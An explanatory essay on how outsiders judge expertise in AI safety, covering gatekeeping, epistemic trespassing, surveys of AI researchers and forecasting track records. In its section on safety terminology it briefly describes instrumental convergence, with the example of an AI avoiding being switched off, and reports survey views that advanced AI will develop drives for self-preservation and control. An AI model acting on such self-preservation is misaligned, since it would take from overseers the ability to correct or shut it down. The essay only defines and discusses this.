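# Who Counts as an Expert on AI Safety: Gatekeeping, Non-Technical Expertise and Fame

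## Expertise and how outsiders recognise it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or a loss of human control, and how to prevent it. The people who work on it include machine learning researchers, security engineers, philosophers, lawyers and policy analysts. They disagree about how large the dangers are, but companies and governments still have to act on somebody's advice. No body licenses AI safety experts, no degree is compulsory, and the field is too young to have settled on a test of competence. Who counts as an expert therefore depends largely on gatekeeping, which means deciding whom to admit to a debate as a credible voice. Gatekeeping can be formal, as when a minister fills an advisory panel, but it is often just a passing remark that someone has never trained a model.

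The problem of how outsiders can recognise an expert goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. A novice has no opinions on the technical matter, or too little confidence in them to evaluate the experts' answers, and so has to judge the experts themselves. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

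Goldman distinguishes real experts, who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can apply them to new questions, from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be real experts. A patient choosing a surgeon can rely on medical schools, licensing boards and hospital records to check whether the surgeon's reputation is deserved, without having to assess the surgery itself. An official who receives a warning about an AI model has very few comparable institutions or records to consult.

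### One question, four kinds of competence

Who counts as an expert depends on the question, and questions about AI safety tend to combine several smaller ones. For example, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a company has to work out what the model can do, how people will use it, how likely harm is, and how much harm is acceptable.

Suppose an AI model answers medical questions from the public. Finding out what it can do takes technical expertise, meaning trained competence in building or studying AI systems. People with this expertise can design test cases, check whether a high score reflects memorised answers, and probe for abilities that ordinary use would not reveal. But even if they find that one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, they still do not know how people will use the model, such as whether a frightened parent will describe symptoms accurately or a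 teenager will ask about doses for some other purpose. Nurses, pharmacists and social scientists know more about that than most engineers do.

Estimating the likelihood of harm requires both kinds of knowledge and a separate skill. At ten million questions a week, an error rate of one in a thousand produces ten thousand dangerous answers. If one reader in twenty acts on such an answer before a doctor intervenes, five hundred people a week are at risk. If one in a thousand does, ten people are. The estimate varies fifty-fold even though the engineers' measurement is the same in both cases. Epidemiologists and risk analysts routinely work with this kind of uncertainty. Assessing a model that could help with a cyberattack would require different experts.

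Measurement cannot settle how much harm is acceptable. The same model might spare thousands of people a dangerous delay in seeking treatment, and weighing them against the five hundred requires a judgement about fairness, consent and who bears the loss. Ethicists and lawyers have relevant training, but the people exposed to the risk and their elected representatives also have a claim to a say, which doesn't depend on training. The four parts cannot be fully separated, since the harm a mistake would do affects how much evidence is enough to call a system safe (philosophers call this inductive risk). Even so, the person best qualified on one part can be an amateur on another.

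### Boundary-work

People with authority over one part of a question have reasons to claim authority over all of it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists argue in practice for a line between science and other activities when money, jobs or authority depend on it. He left aside philosophers' long search for the feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's proposal of falsifiability, the possibility that evidence could refute a theory. Scientists do boundary-work when they pick out certain characteristics of science and use them to place another activity outside it. Gieryn expected to find boundary-work where a profession wants to expand into someone else's territory, keep rivals out of its own, or protect itself from outside control.

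In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists tried to keep their rivals, the phrenologists, out of science. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty and that an organ's size shows the strength of its faculty, so a practitioner can read character from the bumps on a skull. George Combe, phrenology's loudest Scottish advocate, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists and their allies argued that Combe's religious and political ambitions had spoiled his judgement of the evidence, and that the theory was too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton's experiments contradicted a phrenological claim about the cerebellum, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science and not an exact one.

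They also argued over who should judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe answered that the anatomists could not judge fairly because they had already declared their contempt. He told audiences in 1818 to observe nature and test the claims for themselves. Hamilton saw no use in putting fine points of anatomy before an ignorant public. Each side presented its own choice of judge as more scientific, and Combe compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose truths the experts of their day had at first denied.

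The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but still excluded Combe.

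The insiders who rejected phrenology were protecting their jobs, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Gieryn accuses nobody of bad faith, and showing that an expert is doing boundary-work proves little about whether the boundary is in the wrong place. Outsiders should be wary of how easily experts can move the boundary. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, another of Gieryn's cases, described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the Church, and as theoretical and above practical use when arguing against engineers. An AI developer could make the same switch, treating safety as an engineering matter when a philosopher objects and as a matter of values when an engineer does.

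### Who can do the work and who can discuss it

Gieryn explains how people draw the line, but not where they should draw it. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) try to answer that second question in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They also discuss the phrenology dispute, citing the historian Steven Shapin's finding that what Edinburgh's brain scientists observed tended to match their position in local politics. They argue that this does not mean the scientists should have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain, because political influence on science does not make politics a legitimate source of scientific conclusions.

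Collins and Evans distinguish two opposing worries about whom decision-makers consult. The problem of legitimacy arises when decision-makers listen only to certified experts, because they miss what others know and invite popular opposition. The problem of extension arises once they consult more widely, because nothing then marks where to stop. In Collins and Evans's view, scholars of science had dealt with legitimacy by showing that certified scientists have no monopoly on relevant knowledge, but had then found no grounds for excluding anyone. Collins and Evans later described the target of their 2002 paper as a belief then dominant in their own discipline, that giving scientists less influence and ordinary citizens more rights would solve the troubles of science in policy. They conceded in the paper that the pressing fault in everyday politics was still credentialed experts pronouncing in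 secret. Political decisions also come faster than scientific consensus, so nobody could wait to learn in hindsight who the real experts had been.

One way of sorting people by expertise comes from sociologists' own fieldwork. A sociologist who studies a science begins with no expertise in it. With time, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. Most visiting sociologists never acquire contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and add to it.

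People can have contributory expertise without a certificate. After the Chernobyl disaster dropped radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists had to decide how to treat the sheep there. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that local farmers had a great deal of relevant knowledge about the habits of hill sheep and how rainwater behaves on the fells, but that the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans call such people "experience-based experts" rather than "lay experts", which they consider a contradiction in terms. They stress that these experts form small specialist groups and are not spread through the whole population.

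Collins and Evans draw the line between specialists and non-specialists, with certified and uncertified people on both sides. In their scheme, scientists outside their own specialism have no more technical authority than other citizens, so a distinguished machine learning researcher asked about the spread of an engineered virus counts as a member of the public. They add that the wider scientific community often becomes certain about a dispute sooner than the few people working on it, because it hears a simplified account. Everyone keeps a say as a citizen or as somebody with a stake in the outcome, but this is a political right, not expertise. In the release question, that right bears most directly on how much harm is acceptable.

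The scheme's inventors admit that it has a gap. Someone has to decide which fields are relevant before asking who is an expert within them, and the inventors offer almost no guidance on this beyond an appeal to the shared judgement of Western scientific society. That judgement is enough to include astronomy and exclude astrology, but it helps much less with AI safety, where participants disagree about whether fields such as moral philosophy or the history of earlier technologies are relevant.

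Collins and Evans devised the imitation game to test whether interactional expertise is more than being a good talker. It is a Turing test with a human in place of the computer, in which someone without practical experience of a subject tries to pass as someone who has it. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), the experiments on interactional expertise began in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people thoroughly immersed in a group's language were indistinguishable in conversation from full practitioners, while people without that immersion could be told apart.

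Collins later took a harder version of the test, described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). The paper dates Collins's first contact with the field, which studies ripples in spacetime, to 1972, when physicists were arguing over whether Joe Weber had already detected the waves. A physics professor at Cardiff University set eight technical questions, and Collins's answers were marked alongside those of gravitational-wave physicists, physicists from other specialisms and other sociologists. Collins's marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were markedly better than those of the other two groups.

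That is decent evidence that long immersion without practice can produce correct technical talk. But the test covered only one candidate and eight questions, and few policy advisers will match Collins's some four decades of acquaintance with the field. The immersion also did not make Collins a physicist. According to *Expertise revisited I*, Collins's attempt to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis was futile and ended in a heated argument with the physicists. Someone who has spent years among AI researchers may similarly be able to question them closely and explain their work to a minister, but still be unable to run a reliable test of a model.

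### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Categories like these help people who already know who has which kind of expertise, but a novice doesn't know that. Goldman lists five things a novice can consider when two putative experts contradict each other: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

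Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot judge whether it is true. The novice can still watch how an argument goes. If one speaker rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this inference as delicate, because quick, smooth answers may show only that the speaker has been coached. Language models have made such answers even easier to produce. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), a model drew on ten fringe physics papers to answer questions about gravitational waves. One answer accepted that detectors had recorded real signals and disputed only their physical nature, as a well-informed sceptic might. Experts gave it and similar answers two marks out of ten or less, against six or more for mainstream ones. A reader without a background in physics would have had trouble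 seeing why. Novices face a further difficulty in AI safety, where the decisive evidence is often test results that a company has not published in full.

A novice could side with the majority of experts, but Goldman holds that additional opinions add weight only to the extent that the experts reached them somewhat independently. AI safety researchers often share employers, teachers and funders. The novice would also have to decide whom to count, and people dispute who belongs to this field. Surveys of machine learning researchers and of people who work full-time on catastrophic risk cover different groups, and a novice has no neutral way to choose between them.

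On Goldman's account, a credential records agreement between experts and a trainee. Those who award it confirm that the trainee has mastered the methods they regard as fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. Its value as evidence of expertise is therefore limited by what the certifiers themselves know. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, where credentials are common but, Dawes argued, real expertise is much in doubt. In AI safety, a doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands what a system can do, poor evidence that they understand how people will use it, and no evidence that they can judge how much harm is acceptable. No generally recognised qualification yet covers all three.

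An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover, and they matter. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows that only one of two experts has a stake should lean towards the other. In AI safety that contrast is rare. Many of the people who know the most capable models best work for the companies that sell them and may own shares in those companies. Discounting everybody with a stake would therefore leave very few people who have seen the systems from inside. Some of the companies' critics also have a stake, because they depend on donors who give out of fear of AI, or on an audience that shares that fear. Goldman also warns that a bias can run through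 a whole research community when competition for funds tempts its members to overstate their evidence to outsiders.

Goldman puts most hope in track records. Outsiders can sometimes check a prediction later even if they couldn't judge it when an expert made it. Only an astronomer can say today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. An expert who is repeatedly right must have some knowledge or method that others lack, especially when there are too many possible answers for luck to explain the success. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others and for the people they train.

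Judgements of safety fit this pattern badly, although forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do fit it fairly well. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible follows, the model may have been safe, the precautions may have worked, or the world may have been lucky. A forecast of catastrophe is close to a yes-or-no prediction and may take decades to resolve. If it came true, people would have little opportunity to use that success to decide whom to trust. The evidence Goldman values most is therefore scarcest for the most serious risks.

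Goldman's conclusion is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A novice who gives up on judging people might decide to study the issue directly. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, that route is extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a significant edge over anyone who tries it.

### Experts outside their field

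An expert who moves into another field is a novice there, and may be slow to notice. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named this problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). An epistemic trespasser is competent to make good judgements in one field but passes judgement in another where they lack that competence. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud.

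Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert who trespasses on another field lacks its evidence, its skills, or both. The fault lies in holding a confident opinion about the other field's subject, not in looking into it. An expert who recognises the trespass has reason to be less confident, unless they have a defence. Ballantyne considers three defences. The trespasser may have grounds to think that the other field contains nothing relevant, that evidence from their own field settles the matter conclusively, or that skills from their own field carry over.

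Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed. An outsider is badly placed to declare a field worthless, and conclusive evidence would normally have ended the debate already. Psychologists also find that skills transfer poorly. In one experiment, middle-school students were given a set of ordinary sums that included a question asking the age of a ship's captain, given only that the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters of them answered with a number. Adults in a new field can make the same kind of mistake by applying a familiar method where it doesn't work, and their ignorance of the field both causes the mistake and hides it from them. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that people who trespass on other fields can claim relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a justified trespasser must also have a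 refined sense of how, and to whom, to defer.

This criticism applies to engineers as much as to philosophers who talk about neural networks. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field, and whether to release a model is plainly such a question. A machine learning researcher who declares a model safe for the public has made judgements about users, probabilities and acceptable harm, while an ethicist who declares it unsafe has made a judgement about what it can do.

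Ballantyne suspects that most important questions cannot be answered without trespassing, so he looks for responsible ways to do it. Experts can become competent in the second field, which takes years, or limit their confidence to the part they know. They can make a conditional claim, such as "if one reader in twenty acts on a wrong answer, this error rate is too high." They can also work with someone from the other field who can tell them when they are wrong. The engineer in the medical example would need a pharmacist's help to find out whether one in twenty is close to the true figure.

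## What AI researchers know about safety and how well they forecast

Journalists and officials looking for an AI expert often choose someone who has published machine learning research. If publishing such research is good evidence of expertise in AI safety, these researchers should know the main ideas of safety research and predict AI's progress better than other people do. Survey teams and forecasting organisations have tested both expectations, and their results depend heavily on whom they counted as an expert and how they worded the questions.

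### Whom the surveys count

No register of AI experts exists, so each survey team has to draw up its own list. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report their answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

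O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed a wider group for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They invited almost 100,000 people whose names appeared on AI papers posted since 2020 to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal. They analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024, including some from scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people it called AI experts for a report in April 2025. According to O’Donovan and colleagues, the experts Pew surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

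AI Impacts and the UCL team both treat authorship as expertise, whatever the paper was about. They therefore count someone who has spent ten years improving image recognition as an expert on whether AI will cause human extinction, but not a hospital pharmacist who has watched patients misuse a chatbot. The choice of venues also affects which AI researchers are included. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the top conferences on AI and ethics.

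Some newer projects define experts more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions about AI every month. The 277 experts in the institute's *Wave 2* report (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers consulted more than 270 people, including risk and governance staff from financial firms and specialists at the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. A newspaper could fairly call any of these groups "AI experts", though fewer than a quarter of the *Wave 2* experts were computer scientists.

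The AI Impacts and UCL surveys are also getting old. Their respondents had not seen most of what AI systems can now do, so their views on AI's abilities are mainly of historical interest. Their views on risk are worth examining because people still quote them.

### Three per cent and five per cent

The AI Impacts survey is best known for finding that half of its respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent or more. The UCL survey's best-known finding seems to point the other way, since only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of that survey's written answers into categories, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

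That conclusion is too strong, because the two surveys asked different questions. The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", while AI Impacts asked for a probability, which doesn't show how respondents rank that risk against others. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity at some point, and is certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year, can sensibly answer "fraud" to UCL and "5 per cent" to AI Impacts, and so contribute to both headlines. Somebody who weighs each danger by the number of lives at stake might put extinction first even at 5 per cent, but the UCL team did not ask respondents to weigh dangers that way.

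The answers were also spread thinly. The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, and the largest, malicious use, accounted for 10.6 per cent. Nearly nine in ten answers fell into other categories, but that doesn't show that the researchers who gave them were unconcerned about criminals and hostile armies using AI. Existential risk, at 3.4 per cent, was close to inequality (3.8 per cent), privacy (4.0 per cent) and bias (4.5 per cent).

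The 3 per cent figure also depends heavily on how the team defined "existential risk". It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). The team could put one answer in up to three categories, so the figures may overlap, but up to about a tenth of respondents raised at least one of these four concerns. Karanam acknowledges that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even so, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of misuse or overuse. The survey is therefore good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' first worry, though it doesn't show that they think the chance is negligible.

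Given a list of possible harms, the researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Over a third of the public did not believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and the public figures come from a 2023 British government survey. But it gives little support to the idea that technical training reveals a different set of dangers. Researchers may have identified disinformation as a problem independently, or they may have been influenced by the same news coverage as the public.

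### The quarrel over AI Impacts

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and asking them to forecast it. In their view, asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for them to describe risk in other terms. They also point out that AI Impacts was already focused on existential risk when it chose the questions.

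Some of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey had similar complaints in early 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that several of them asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival.

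Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, answers these criticisms in *FAQ* (2025). People frightened of AI may have been more likely to reply, but Grace says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered payment to attract people with no strong feelings. Of those who answered anything, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also worded its main extinction question in three ways and assigned the versions at random. The median answer was 5 per cent for two versions and 10 per cent for the third.

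Grace also compares the two surveys' response rates, giving 15 per cent for AI Impacts and 4 per cent for UCL. The UCL paper reports 7.6 per cent because it counts everybody who started the survey, while Grace counts only the 4,260 replies that the UCL team analysed. The AI Impacts figure also includes people who did not finish, so 7.6 per cent is the fairer figure to compare it with. The AI Impacts rate is still about twice as high, but in both surveys the great majority of researchers did not respond.

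Grace's best evidence against bias comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10 per cent called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which meant at most a few conversations, the median chance of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Activists therefore cannot have produced the headline figure. But this also makes it hard to treat the figure as expert judgement. Training in machine learning may have informed these respondents' guesses, but they can hardly have studied the risk.

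Wording can greatly affect estimates of extinction risk. Grace describes a 2023 experiment in which one group of respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that the effect would hold up widely, since nobody else seems to have found it and many AI researchers gave answers well above 5 per cent. Still, if examples can change someone's estimate that much, the person did not hold it very firmly.

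The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Grace sees little reason to regard the forecasts as highly reliable, and accepts that AI researchers commonly seem to worry more about things other than extinction. Grace still thinks researchers are worth asking, because the survey disproves the old claim that nobody in AI was worried and because every policy rests on some guess about the future. Karanam says researchers' opinions are valuable for what they reveal about the people steering the technology, not for their power to predict. AI Impacts has the stronger argument about sampling, but its critics are right that a median of 5 per cent is a poor substitute for a risk analysis.

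### Knowledge of safety research

AI researchers often have a low opinion of what outsiders know. In the UCL survey, more of them named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4 per cent) than named existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that they tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, attributing public mistrust of a technology to ignorance. They also want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science. The team also asked whether computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. The 2026 paper reports that similar proportions agreed in universities, companies and the public sector, but it does not give an overall share.

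Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people how much they knew about the research on those risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) All had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and around ten were safety researchers.

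Field chose four terms from machine learning and four from safety research, running from the basic to the specialised, and asked people how well they knew each. The safety terms were:

- **The AI alignment problem:** how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
- **Scalable oversight:** methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge of them.
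- **Instrumental convergence:** the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, a system that runs a warehouse has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot run the warehouse while it is off.
- **Coherent extrapolated volition:** the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

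The figures below are the percentages who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80 | 77 |
| Instrumental convergence | 70 | 63 |
| Scalable oversight | 63 | 58 |
| AI alignment problem | 30 | 33 |
| Markov random fields | 44 | 41 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26 | 43 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 2 |
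| Machine learning algorithms | 0 | 0 |

The abstract misreports one of these results when it says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16 per cent knew a little, and the remaining 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37 per cent had some knowledge of the idea, and others had heard the name.

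Even with that correction, a large share of trained people did not know terms that safety researchers use constantly. But over 40 per cent of them were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data) and with Markov random fields (a way of representing how many variables depend on one another). AI research is divided into specialisms, and researchers forget or never learn what their own work doesn't need. The same was true of safety researchers, who knew the safety terms better than the other groups did but the machine learning terms slightly less well, Markov random fields in particular.

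Field also found that the people least worried about catastrophe tended to know the least about safety research. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. That correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

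Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the survey leaves room for other explanations. People who find a field unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary, and those who find it gripping go and work in it. George Combe, who promoted phrenology, surely knew more of its terms than the Edinburgh anatomists who rejected it. The ten safety researchers in the survey could also account for a good part of the correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism, because they knew the terms and rejected the sceptical statements much more firmly than anyone else. Only about 25 of the 111 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so ten people can make a large difference.

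Part of Field's study tested more directly whether scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Some read Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the alignment problem, or a vivid scenario of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Others read a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the first two passages should have reduced it. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. The groups were small, so the test could have missed a small effect, and a longer course of study might have changed opinions more than a few minutes' reading did.

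People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term means. Seventy-seven per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A vocabulary test measures familiarity with the literature, and someone can reason well about a danger without being familiar with what has been written about it.

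The sample limits all of these findings. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. The safety researchers among them are far too few to represent the field, and most came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the study. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case machine learning researchers are even less familiar with it than the survey suggests. The survey supports a modest point about credentials, that a record in machine learning doesn't show that somebody has read the safety literature. Experts who dismiss that literature without reading it are trespassing in Ballantyne's sense, even though the subject is AI.

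### The forecasting record

Knowing the literature is only one sign of expertise. Goldman considered track records the most promising sign, and technical experts now have a track record in forecasting, at least for AI's progress.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. By September 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. Three are standard language model tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold medal performance at the International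 Mathematical Olympiad for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, but the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the other group did, which suggests that knowing the subject helped.

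The tournament's climate questions suggest another reading, that experts may simply tend to be optimistic about progress in whatever they study. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. On both AI and climate, the experts expected more of technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology, because only AI sped up. Four AI questions are too few to tell whether the experts did better on them through insight or through this general optimism.

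Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group beat two crude rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups would have. An official who can consult twenty forecasters is therefore probably better off combining their answers than looking for the best forecaster.

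The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on existential risk to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. A good record on short-term questions, the best evidence a novice can get, therefore doesn't yet help to settle the most important dispute, which is over existential risk.

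### Forecasts since 2025

In August and September 2025, the institute asked its newer panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public all gave broadly similar answers, according to the *Wave 2* report.

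In their written reasons, panellists who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss what companies said. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The panellists therefore disagreed partly about whether to believe a company leader with a commercial interest or the head of an independent institute.

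In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to eighteen months to come true would have done well. This is one writer's scoring of a short period of unusually fast progress, and in a slowdown the same leaders might look foolish. Still, the result complicates Goldman's advice to give less weight to experts with a stake in the matter.

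Todd's scores concern progress, not safety. An executive who correctly predicts that a model will outperform most programmers next year has not shown how likely people are to misuse it.

Experts and superforecasters have both come to expect faster progress in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median forecast for human-level AI in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The review does not settle whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of predicting that human-level AI is about 15 to 25 years away.

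The latest large set of forecasts, from April and May 2026, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of that happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, a middle estimate of 2050. The superforecasters' estimate was 2047. Because the question is partly about other panellists' opinions and uses a different definition from the one AI Impacts used, the 2050 figure doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023.

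A shorter-term question in the same survey asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this in hours of skilled human work, at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that more than four fifths of the rise experts had expected by December had happened within 18 days.

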